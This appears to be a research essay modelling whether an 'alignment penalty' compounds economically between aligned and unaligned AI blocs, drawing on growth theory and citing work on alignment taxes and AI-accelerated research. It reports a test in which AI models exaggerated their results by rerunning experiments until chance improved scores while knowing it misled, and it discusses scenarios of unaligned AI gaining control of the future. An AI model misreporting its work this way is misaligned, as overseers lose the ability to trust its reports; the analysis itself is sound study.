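A one-time loss can come very close to a compounding one if the capital share is close to one. A second factory needs land, minerals and energy as well as machines. If the supply of land, minerals and energy is fixed, capital has diminishing returns even in an economy where machines do all the work, but the returns may diminish very slowly. For decades, the aligned bloc's growth then looks much as it would in an AK economy. Its loss eventually levels off, as in the Solow model, but by then the bloc may have lost most of its output relative to its rival.

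### From the Solow model to the AK model

In the Solow model, a productivity penalty of τ multiplies long-run output by (1−τ)^(1/(1−α)). The exponent is 1.5 when the capital share α is one third and 20 when it is 0.95, and it grows without limit as α approaches one. The table gives the results of a 10% penalty. Its last column shows how long the aligned bloc takes to get halfway to its new path, using Mankiw's figures for American growth and depreciation.

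| Capital share | Aligned output relative to rival's | Aligned share, if otherwise 50% | Aligned share, if otherwise 99% | Years to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 85.4% | 46.1% | 98.8% | 17 |
| 0.6 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 98.7% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 59.0% | 37.1% | 98.3% | 58 |
| 0.95 | 12.2% | 10.8% | 92.3% | 231 |
| 0.99 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.3% | 1,155 |

At a capital share of 0.95, the penalised economy ends with about 12% of its rival's output, although the loss is still formally a level effect. A coalition that would have had 99% of the world's output without the penalty ends with 92%. At a capital share of 0.99, even that coalition ends with almost none of the world's output.

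Mankiw describes the AK model as the limiting case of the neoclassical one. As α approaches one, with growth and depreciation unchanged, the adjustment slows, and at α = 1 it never finishes.

The usual estimate of capital's share of income, one third, counts only physical capital such as machines and buildings. Mankiw argues that skills are capital too, since people give up income while they acquire them. When he wrote, the American minimum wage was about a third of the average wage. He took the minimum wage as roughly what people earn with very little skill, so about two thirds of wages are a return on skills. Adding this to the income from physical capital gives a capital share of about 0.8. On that view, a 10% productivity penalty could eventually reduce output by 41%, even without automation.

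As the capital share rises, it also matters less whether the penalty falls on productivity or on saving. When α is one third, a 10% penalty on saving lowers output about a third as much as a 10% penalty on productivity. When α is 0.95, the saving penalty lowers output by 86.5% and the productivity penalty lowers it by 87.8%, because nearly all of the loss comes from machines the bloc never builds.

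For the same reason, the bloc can undo the damage by saving a little more. With a 10% productivity penalty, it would have to raise its saving from 30% of output to 41% to match its rival's long-run path if α is one third, but only to 33.5% if α is 0.95. In the second case, its people would at first consume about 15% less than the rival's, and in the long run 5% less. So the 88% loss happens only if the aligned bloc saves no more than its rival.

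### Full automation on a fixed amount of land

Trammell and Korinek use a model of this kind for an economy in which AI can do all human work but natural resources are limited. They let land, *W*, stand for everything in fixed supply:

Y = A F(K, L)^α W^(1−α)

*F* combines machines and human labour, and after full automation machines can replace people. People can then increase *F* by building machines alone, and land is the only input they cannot increase. Trammell and Korinek show that with a constant population this is the Solow model, with *F* in place of capital and land in place of labour.

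In the steady state, capital grows as fast as output. Output growth *g* is then the growth rate of productivity plus α times *g* itself, which gives:

g = (growth rate of A)/(1−α)

If productivity grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when α is one third and by 20% when α is 0.95. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the same formula for output per worker in a model where automation raises the capital share. They note that the model predicts rising growth rates and capital shares, but both have historically been fairly stable.

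The growth formula and the penalty formula share the number 1/(1−α), which is the exponent in the latter, because saving magnifies both gains and losses in productivity. So if an economy grows 20 times as fast as its productivity, a 10% penalty multiplies output by 0.9 twenty times, leaving about 12% of it.

Trammell and Korinek took this treatment of resources from the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses deliberately conservative numbers. In Hanson's main example, the exponents on all kinds of capital add up to 0.52 while people still do the work and to 0.77 once machines can replace them. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, partly because he assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. With his exponents, a 10% productivity penalty would lower output by 20% before machines can replace people and by 37% afterwards.

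The figure of 0.95 comes from the share of income that goes to natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek put at under 5%. Their source is Eden and Kuruc (2024), *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, a paper on whether a larger population makes people richer or poorer. Eden and Kuruc count income from underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share of global income from these resources has shown no trend in half a century, even though the world's population doubled.

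The loss depends heavily on the share of income that fixed resources earn. A 10% penalty leaves the aligned bloc with 35% of its rival's output if that share is 10%, 12% if it is 5%, and only 3% if it is 3%. Eden and Kuruc's list of fixed resources omits the land under cities, which also can't be accumulated, so the true share may be higher and the loss smaller.

There is also some reason to doubt that the share would stay at its current level. Eden and Kuruc expect it to remain low partly because they think future populations will be about as large as past ones, but an automated economy could become thousands of times larger than today's.

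### How long the loss looks like compounding

Suppose that α is 0.95, productivity grows by 1% a year and 5% of capital wears out each year. Two equal blocs are growing by 20% a year when one takes on a 10% productivity penalty. Each year, the penalized bloc closes (1−α)(*g* + δ) of the remaining gap to its new path, which is 5% of 25%, or 1.25%. Getting halfway takes about 55 years. In that time, its rival's output doubles 16 times, growing about 65,000-fold.

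The next table compares this bloc's share of combined output with the share of a bloc in an AK economy. Without the penalty, the AK economy would also grow by 20% a year, with 5% depreciation.

| Years | Fixed land, α = 0.95 | AK model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| 20 | 37.0% | 35.3% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 20.5% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 10.9% | 0.0% |

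For the first twenty years the two columns stay within two percentage points of each other. The penalty cuts the aligned bloc's growth to 17.6% a year with fixed land and to 17.5% in the AK model. With fixed land, growth has recovered only to 18.7% after fifty years. An economist with two decades of output figures could hardly tell which model was right, and by the time the difference was obvious, the aligned bloc would have lost much of its share in both models. Lebre de Freitas opens a chapter on the AK model with Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner's remark that a level effect can look like a growth effect for long periods, because real economies may take decades to adjust.

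Putting the formula for *g* into the speed of adjustment gives a simpler expression:

speed = (growth rate of A) + (1−α)δ

So the number of years depends mainly on how fast productivity grows, though faster productivity growth doesn't reduce the final loss. With productivity growth of 1%, half the adjustment never takes more than about 69 years, however close α is to one. (In Mankiw's limiting case, the speed of adjustment falls to zero because he holds growth fixed, whereas here a higher α also makes the economy grow faster.) If AI raised productivity growth to 10% a year, the bloc would complete half the adjustment in under seven years, but its rival's output would double almost 20 times in that time.

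The old dispute about exactly constant returns therefore matters less for the alignment penalty. Solow objected that the AK model fails if returns to capital are even slightly off constant, and he was right about the long run. But the AK model still describes the first twenty years after a penalty quite well in an economy with α at 0.95, where returns diminish. Similarly, McCallum (1996), in *Neoclassical vs. Endogenous Growth Analysis*, thought it very unlikely that anyone could strictly justify steady growth in models like AK, because they need such special parameter values, but he thought their predictions might be reasonably accurate anyway. Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists pay too much attention to these knife-edge conditions because they concentrate on long-run outcomes.

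In *Endogenous Growth*, Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) take Jones and Manuelli's idea that returns need only become constant in the long run and apply it to the knowledge used to produce new ideas. They allow, however, that the return on physical capital might reasonably fall to zero. Machines could keep a positive return on a fixed amount of land only if they were good enough substitutes for the land. Trammell and Korinek think it optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all.

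### When nothing can replace the fixed factor

Setting α to 0.95 in the formula is already a favorable assumption about how much machines add to output. It means that doubling the number of machines raises output by 93%, no matter how many there already are or how little land each one has. This must stop being true at some point, if only because machines need energy.

Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronic equipment occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

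But a factor of 5,000 is only about 12 doublings. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing by 20% a year would need all of that sunlight after about 43 years. By then, the aligned bloc in the example would produce 40% as much as its rival and would be less than halfway through its adjustment. Growth could continue past that point if the economy used less energy per unit of output or if sunlight were collected in space.

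Many estimates suggest that energy and other inputs are poor substitutes in the short run and better ones over longer periods. Trammell and Korinek suspect that the resource share has stayed low only because technology keeps getting more out of each unit of resources. If machines and resources are poor substitutes even in the long run, output after full automation eventually depends almost entirely on the resources:

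Y ≈ ZW

*Z* is the amount of output that technology can get from each unit of *W*. More machines now add almost nothing to output, so the capital share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of the resources. Output grows only if *Z* does, so growth stops if *Z* can't be improved any further.

A hard limit can close much of the gap between the blocs. When the capital share is near zero, the exponent in the penalty formula falls from 20 to about one, so a 10% penalty on everything lowers output by only 10%. If the penalty affects only how well machines work, the aligned bloc can catch up completely by using more machines with the same resources.

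Suppose the same two AK blocs, growing by 10% and 8.5% a year, each have enough sunlight to produce 1,000 times the unaligned bloc's starting output, and machines cannot replace sunlight at all. The unaligned bloc reaches this limit after 69 years, when the aligned bloc produces only 32% as much. The aligned bloc keeps growing and reaches the same limit about 13 years later. From then on the two produce the same amount, but the aligned bloc spends 11% of its output on replacing worn-out machines, compared with 10% for the unaligned bloc. If aligned AI also produces 10% less from each unit of sunlight, the aligned bloc's output stops growing at 90% of its rival's.

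This recovery depends on each bloc owning its half of the sunlight from the start. If instead nobody owned it at first, and each bloc permanently claimed more as its output grew, the two blocs would have claimed all of it after about 73 years, with the aligned bloc holding 23%. Christiano's distant stars fit this second case, since nobody has claimed them yet.

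## What if the penalty slows research?

In Solow's model, an alignment penalty compounds if it persistently slows productivity growth, which it could do by slowing research. Aligned AI may be less effective at finding new technology, or a bloc may spend some of its researchers' time and computing power on safety. But a bloc whose research is 10% less effective will not necessarily grow 10% more slowly for ever. That depends on how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and on whether people or machines do the research.

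### Romer's model and Jones's model

Trammell and Korinek write the growth rate of technology as

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they make progress less than twice as fast, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, keeping the same growth rate after technology has doubled takes twice as many researchers.

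In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is 1. Ideas never get harder to find, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If the bloc's researchers are 10% less effective, its technology grows 10% more slowly forever, just as it would with 10% fewer researchers.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that rich countries had greatly increased their number of researchers without growing any faster. In his model β is above zero, so lasting growth requires ever more researchers. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth*. Technology grows at a steady rate only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. If λ/β is one third and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year.

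Making every researcher 10% less effective doesn't change how fast their number grows, so long-run growth stays the same. The penalty multiplies the level of technology by

(1−τ)^(λ/β)

With λ/β at one third, a 10% penalty leaves technology 3.5% lower. The gap stops widening there because the penalised bloc has used up fewer of the easy ideas, so its next ideas are easier to find by just enough to make up for its weaker researchers.

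The table shows how far a 10% penalty on research puts a bloc's technology behind its rival's. In both models, technology would grow by 1% a year without the penalty. In Jones's model, λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year.

| Years | Romer's model | Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
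| 200 | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 39.3% | 3.5% |

Ten years of data could not distinguish the two models, because the penalty initially slows growth by a tenth in both. In Jones's model, the bloc then closes about 3% of the remaining gap to its new path each year. This rate is λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.5, the final loss would still be 3.5%, but the adjustment would take twice as long. Trammell and Korinek note that the best-known estimate gives only the ratio of λ to β, not the value of either. Economists can therefore estimate the final loss without knowing how soon it will arrive.

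### When machines do the research

Now suppose that machines can do research as well as people can, while producing goods still requires human labour. Research input then depends on the amount of capital, which grows with output. Output in turn is roughly proportional to *A* times *L*, where *L* now stands for the population. Replacing researchers with capital gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

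Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. This feedback works against the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and which is stronger depends on the sign of λ − β.

If λ is below β, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra machines can make up for. Lasting growth still requires a growing population, but the same population growth now supports faster growth in technology. With λ/β at one third, technology grows at half the rate of population instead of a third. A research penalty still has only a level effect, though a larger one:

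(1−τ)^(λ/(β−λ))

| λ/β | Loss of technology with human researchers | Loss of technology with machine researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 3/5 | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 61.3% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | grows without limit |

In the last column, aligned AI is 10% worse at research only. If it is also 10% worse at producing goods, the bloc can buy fewer research machines. With λ/β at one third, the bloc's technology then ends 10% lower and its output 19% lower.

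If λ equals β, the feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty. A constant population can then sustain constant growth, as in Romer's model, and the penalty compounds. A 10% penalty slows growth by 10% if λ is 1 and by about 5% if λ is 0.5.

If λ is above β, each advance in technology makes the next one come sooner, even with a constant population. Growth is then *hyperbolic*, meaning that its rate keeps rising and the formula gives infinite output at a finite date.

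### A penalty on hyperbolic growth

The simplest hyperbolic economy grows at a rate proportional to its own output. If the growth rate is *kY*, where *k* is a constant, and output starts at Y0, then output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses this formula to argue that a leading country's advantage could keep growing. Suppose two blocs start with equal output and the unaligned one is growing by 5% a year (kY0 = 0.05). Its output becomes infinite after 20 years. The aligned bloc's *k* is 10% lower, so it starts out growing by 4.5% a year.

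| Years | Unaligned bloc's output | Aligned bloc's output | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47.6% |
| 15 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 43.5% |
| 18 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 34.5% |
| 19 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 25.6% |
| 19.9 | 200.0 | 9.6 | 4.6% |
| 20 | infinite | 10.0 | 0.0% |

When its rival's output becomes infinite, the aligned bloc, whose *k* is 10% lower, has grown only tenfold. With a 1% penalty it would have grown a hundredfold, but its share would still be zero. These multiples depend on how strongly growth responds to output. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, the bloc with the 10% penalty would have grown a hundredfold by the time its rival's output became infinite.

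The aligned bloc reaches each level of output at most 2.2 years after its rival, and in the model its output becomes infinite after 22.2 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something must slow both blocs before they reach that point. As with the hard limit on sunlight in the AK example, the aligned bloc would then catch up, here within about two years, if it already owned its share of the resources, but not if they went to whoever arrived first.

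Size matters more in this model than in any of the earlier ones, because a larger bloc grows faster. An accident that destroys a tenth of a bloc's output would leave a fixed gap in an AK economy, but here the gap widens, exactly as it does when *k* is 10% lower.

A large aligned bloc can also outgrow its rival despite the penalty. With a 10% penalty, it needs to start with more than 52.6% of their combined output. If the aligned 99% in Christiano's example formed a single bloc, it would start out growing 89 times as fast as the unaligned 1%, and its output would diverge by the time the minority had grown by about 1%. So if the two blocs don't copy each other's ideas, hyperbolic growth is very bad for an aligned bloc that starts level with its rival but very good for one that starts with a large majority.

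### How large is λ/β?

In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input equals λ/β. Trammell and Korinek review several estimates that use this ratio.

For the whole American economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research effort had grown about three times as fast as technology, which makes the ratio about one third. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) argue that this is too low. As a larger share of the population went into research, the average researcher became less able, so effective research input grew more slowly than the number of researchers. They adjust for this and estimate a ratio of about three fifths. Their correction matters for AI because a company can expand by running more copies of its best model, without adding weaker ones.

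Some industries have much higher ratios. The efficiency of computer chips has doubled about every 18 months, while the number of people doing chip research has grown only a fifth as fast, so λ/β is about 5. This assumes that discoveries made elsewhere did not contribute to the chip industry's progress. For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) looked at how much computing power AI systems need to reach a given level of ability. The requirement has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken a little over a year to double, so the ratio is above 1.

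A ratio above 1 in software would allow growth to speed up without new chips. If AI systems do the research and it halves the computing power they need, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But the ratio for technology in general might still be one third or three fifths. An alignment penalty on software research could then put a bloc's AI far behind its rival's in a few years, while its farms and railways fell behind much less.

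The estimates come from human research, and automation could change both exponents. It might raise λ, because more computing power can run larger AI systems as well as more of them, whereas extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues (2019) suggest that ideas get harder to find partly because no human can consider large combinations of earlier ideas at once. If larger AI models can, β might be lower for them.

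Growth could also surge temporarily even if λ stays below β. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. A sudden increase in research input makes technology grow faster in Jones's model too, until ideas become hard enough to find that growth slows again.

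If machines also do more of the work of production, growth can be hyperbolic even when λ/β is below 1. Trammell and Korinek show that λ/β then only has to exceed 1 − α. In the fully automated economy with fixed land and α at 0.95, that threshold is 0.05, far below even the estimate of one third. The aligned bloc's loss in that economy levelled off only because productivity grew at a fixed rate. If machines also did the research, the gap between two equal blocs would keep widening until resources became a much tighter limit.

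### What could hold automated research back

Research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of research labour. On this assumption, AI researchers who are 10% less effective slow progress in algorithms by only about 5%. Developers also improve their models by training them with more computing power, which this penalty doesn't affect, so the models' overall rate of improvement falls by about 3%. Safety tests that use up a tenth of the computing power would slow progress further.

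The need for experiments also weakens the feedback. Past progress in software came partly from the growing supply of chips, so comparing it with the number of researchers alone exaggerates what the researchers achieved. If AI labour multiplied while computing power stayed the same, the ratio for labour alone could well be below 1. Eth and Davidson's estimate is not far above 1 before correcting for this, so it is weak evidence for explosive growth from software alone.

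Data could be scarce too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has advanced quickly partly because developers found ways to use the vast amount of text on the internet, and that further progress may require records of what people learn at work. If so, research would speed up only as fast as the economy that supplies those records, because virtual researchers cannot produce them by thinking, however many there are.

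Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Alwyn Young and others have proposed models in which growth approaches a ceiling as researchers are added. Both blocs would approach this ceiling as their supply of AI researchers grew. If the alignment penalty is like having a tenth fewer researchers, the gap between their growth rates shrinks towards zero. But if a safety check makes each of the aligned bloc's experiments take a ninth longer, its ceiling is 10% lower and the penalty compounds. Better AI might raise the ceiling over time, but Trammell and Korinek say that one can only speculate about how fast.

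Profits may set another limit. A firm that invents a better process earns extra money only until a competitor improves on it. If inventions came ever faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and firms would stop investing in research before growth became explosive. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* includes a model in which automating part of research slows growth for this reason.

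### Evidence from AI companies

AI companies already use their own models for research, so there is some direct evidence on the feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence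 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress, which is met when the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what Anthropic wrote about the threshold in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the amendment of 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the amendment of 10 November, it had decided that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's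 Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its July 2026 models, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

AI's share of the acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for these purchases brings AI's share below half. Epoch AI, a research group, also found a speed-up in three of four measures of AI ability across the industry, but it seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if AI isn't speeding up research.

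Even if AI caused the entire doubling, that would not tell us whether λ is above β, because Jones's model also predicts faster growth for a while after a large increase in research input. It depends on whether progress keeps accelerating or slows again as ideas get harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace. That multiple would have to keep rising just to hold the new pace, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. However, one year is very little time to see them, and faster progress on well-specified tasks need not mean equally fast productivity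 growth elsewhere.

AI working alone has done much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human paper, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Two newer models also failed to match the human result, even though their training data probably included the paper.

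These findings are compatible with METR's, because Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas themselves and leave much of the remaining work to AI. But if people still supply part of the research input, only the machines' part grows with output, so the feedback is weaker. If machines account for half of the exponent λ and people for the other half, λ/β would have to exceed 2 for hyperbolic growth while production still needs human labour. The estimate for chips is above 2, and the estimate for the whole economy is far below it. With λ/β at one third, a 10% penalty on the machines' half of research would leave technology only about 2% lower.

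Owen and Bye also found that both models exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would be misleading. People therefore had to check every claim, which reduces the benefit of using AI for research. A bloc that can trust its AI researchers could skip some of that checking, so alignment might speed up research for people who rely on AI. But an unaligned AI doing research for its own purposes would gain nothing by misleading itself, so the penalty could still be positive against such a rival.

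## Which kinds of alignment cost would compound?

Alignment can have costs other than slower research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written while he led a safety team at OpenAI, Jan Leike divides alignment costs into three types. The performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does a task than its unaligned counterpart. The development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that alignment takes. The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between training a model and having a version aligned well enough to release.

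Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes similar distinctions. A system is performance-competitive if it works about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100% and τ is 50%, because the same chips do half as much work. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% and τ is 23%. Leike's figure for the second case is 40%, which includes the answer that the unaligned model also has to write.

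Whether an alignment cost compounds also depends on how often the bloc incurs it, and on whether it reduces capital, output, saving or research. The table shows what eventually happens to the proportional gap in output between two separate blocs, assuming they start equal and do not copy each other's technology. The last column describes the hyperbolic economy, where growth speeds up as output rises.

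| Alignment cost | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front loss of capital | Gap closes | Gap stays fixed | Gap widens |
| Single delay | Gap closes | Gap stays fixed | Gap widens |
| Delay with every model generation | Levels off if work on the next model starts on schedule, otherwise widens | Gap widens | Gap widens |
| Running cost on output | Gap levels off | Gap widens | Gap widens |
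| Lower saving rate | Gap levels off | Gap widens | Gap widens |
| Handicap in research | Levels off if ideas get harder to find fast enough, otherwise widens | Gap widens | Gap widens |

### Paying once

Leike notes that finding an alignment method that worked for models of any ability would be a one-time development cost. If that cost used up a tenth of the aligned bloc's capital, the bloc's output in the Solow model with Mankiw's figures would start 3.5% below its rival's, and would be 1.7% lower after 17 years and 0.5% lower after 50. In an AK economy, the bloc's output would remain 10% lower permanently. In a hyperbolic economy that would otherwise reach infinite output in 20 years, the bloc would produce less than a third as much as its rival by year 19.

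A single delay works in much the same way. Suppose the aligned bloc gets equally good AI a year late and doesn't grow while it waits. Under diminishing returns, it later catches up. In an AK economy growing by 10% a year, it stays about 10% behind. In the hyperbolic example, it stays one year behind its rival, but the proportional gap in output widens as growth speeds up, and by year 19 it produces half as much.

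Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a single AI system improves so rapidly that its owner gains control of the future. In that scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In another of his scenarios, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and no single group has most of the power. A late start is mostly irrelevant there, and cost and performance determine whose values shape the future. The table supports his conclusion about the gradual case as long as returns to capital are diminishing or constant.

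Developers may have to choose between a late system and an inefficient one. Kokotajlo's rough guess was that training AI to have human values would take longer than other approaches but produce a very capable system. Another approach, iterated distillation and amplification, trains AI to imitate humans and then scales it up while keeping it aligned. He expected this approach to get started sooner but produce a less efficient system.

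In the AK example, a year's delay leaves the bloc with about 10% less capital relative to its rival, while a 10% running penalty lowers its growth by 1.5 percentage points every year. In less than seven years, the running penalty sets the bloc back more than the delay would. In the hyperbolic example, a bloc growing by 5% a year is also better off waiting a year, since a 10% running penalty can eventually put it 2.2 years behind. But if the bloc is already growing by 50% a year, the running penalty puts it less than three months behind, so waiting a year is far worse.

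### Delays that repeat

According to Leike, OpenAI took about nine months to collect data for, train and test an aligned version of GPT-3, and could later do the same work in about three. These figures are from 2023 or earlier. Whether the delay compounds depends on whether the next model has to wait for this work, which the figures don't show.

Suppose a new generation of AI comes out every year and is twice as efficient as the last. If alignment work delays each release by three months but work on the next model starts on schedule, the aligned bloc is always three months behind. With smooth progress, its AI is about 16% less efficient than its rival's at any given time. This penalty reduces output continually, so the output gap between the blocs levels off under diminishing returns and widens under constant returns.

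If the next model has to wait until the current one is aligned, perhaps because the bloc needs the aligned AI to help build it, each generation takes 15 months instead of 12. After ten years the bloc has produced eight generations and its rival ten, so the bloc's AI is a quarter as efficient as its rival's. After twenty years it is one-sixteenth as efficient. The gap now widens even in the Solow model, because the delays slow productivity growth. Copying the rival's technology could stop the gap from widening, but only if the copied system did not need to be aligned again.

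OpenAI's delay shrank with practice, but Leike did not expect it to keep shrinking indefinitely. Current alignment methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and at some point models will do work that people struggle to judge. Developers would then need new methods, and the delay could grow again.

### Paying every year

If human reviewers or a second model check an aligned system's work, the checking reduces output for as long as it continues, like the productivity penalty in the Solow and AK examples.

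A development tax can also recur. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost does not depend on model size, so the percentage could fall as models grow. But he thought larger budgets would justify larger alignment teams. If alignment takes the same fraction of every development budget, the bloc's effective saving rate is lower, because that money builds no additional capacity.

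Leike considers a case in which AI systems do the alignment work for each new generation. This work would cost 1% of the new system's development budget if the AI doing it had no performance tax. With a 1,000% tax, the work would take eleven times as much computing power and cost 11% of the budget. He thinks a tax that large could be acceptable.

Whether an alignment cost compounds depends on how the economy grows. If AI systems were a bloc's only capital, alignment would take about a tenth of the bloc's investment. With a capital share of one third, output would end up about 5% lower. In the AK example, growth would fall from 10% a year to 8.5%. AI systems are only part of a bloc's capital, so both effects would be smaller.

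Leike adds that the performance tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will end up "compounding from generation to generation". Suppose each new aligned model falls another 10% behind its unaligned counterpart. The first is then 90% as efficient, the second 81%, and the tenth 35%. A penalty that rises like this compounds in every column of the table, because the aligned bloc's productivity grows more slowly than its rival's.

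The effect of a penalty also depends on what people use the AI for, as the last row of the table shows. The same loss of ability keeps output lower if the model does a factory's accounts, and slows research if it designs new chips. In Jones's model, where ideas get harder to find, slower research does less harm than the direct loss of output, since a 10% penalty on research leaves technology only 3.5% lower. If ideas don't get harder to find, slower research is more dangerous, because the penalty compounds even with diminishing returns to capital.

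### The "one-time advantage"

People may save less for a reason unrelated to the technology, which is that they also want to enjoy some of their resources now. In Christiano's example from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the far future, and the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano expects no further change from this cause.

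He is right if people divide their resources once. They might put nine tenths of their wealth into an account for their own enjoyment and a tenth into a fund for the far future. If the fund reinvests everything it earns, as the AI does, then under constant returns the fund and the AI grow at the same rate and their shares never change.

But people might instead spend part of their income every year, including the income from whatever they had set aside. In the AK example, a human bloc that saves 30% of its output grows by 10% a year, while an equally productive AI that saves everything grows by 45%. If the AI starts with 1% of all capital and the humans with 99%, it catches up in about 13 years. So under constant returns, the advantage from a lasting difference in saving compounds.

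Under diminishing returns, a difference in saving has only a level effect, even if the difference lasts forever. If each side keeps its share of the labour force and the capital share is one third, the AI's output ends up 1.8 times what it would have been if the AI had saved like the humans. Its share of total output rises from 1% to 1.8%. With a capital share of 0.95, however, the AI ends up with practically all output, although economists would still call this a level effect.

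Much also depends on whether people spend more as they get richer. Suppose that humans, with 99 of the world's 100 units of capital, spend 70% of their first year's output and never raise that amount. In the AK example, the return on 77 units of capital covers this spending forever. The other 22 units can grow as fast as the AI's one unit, so the AI's share eventually settles at about 4% and humans keep most of the world's resources, even with constant returns.

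In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai called Christiano's treatment "too glib". He was not sure that the advantage was one-time, but his main objection was that even a one-time loss could be disastrous. On reflection, people might wish they had given the far future much more weight. If they devoted only 1% of their resources to it, the AI in the example would get just over half of the long-run influence in a single step.

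Dai also argued that caring too little about the future is one of many mistakes that people make. An aligned AI that defers to its users would go along with those mistakes, while an unaligned AI could exploit them. If users repeatedly made poor investments because they did not understand better ones, their AI would earn less every year, and under constant returns that loss would compound.

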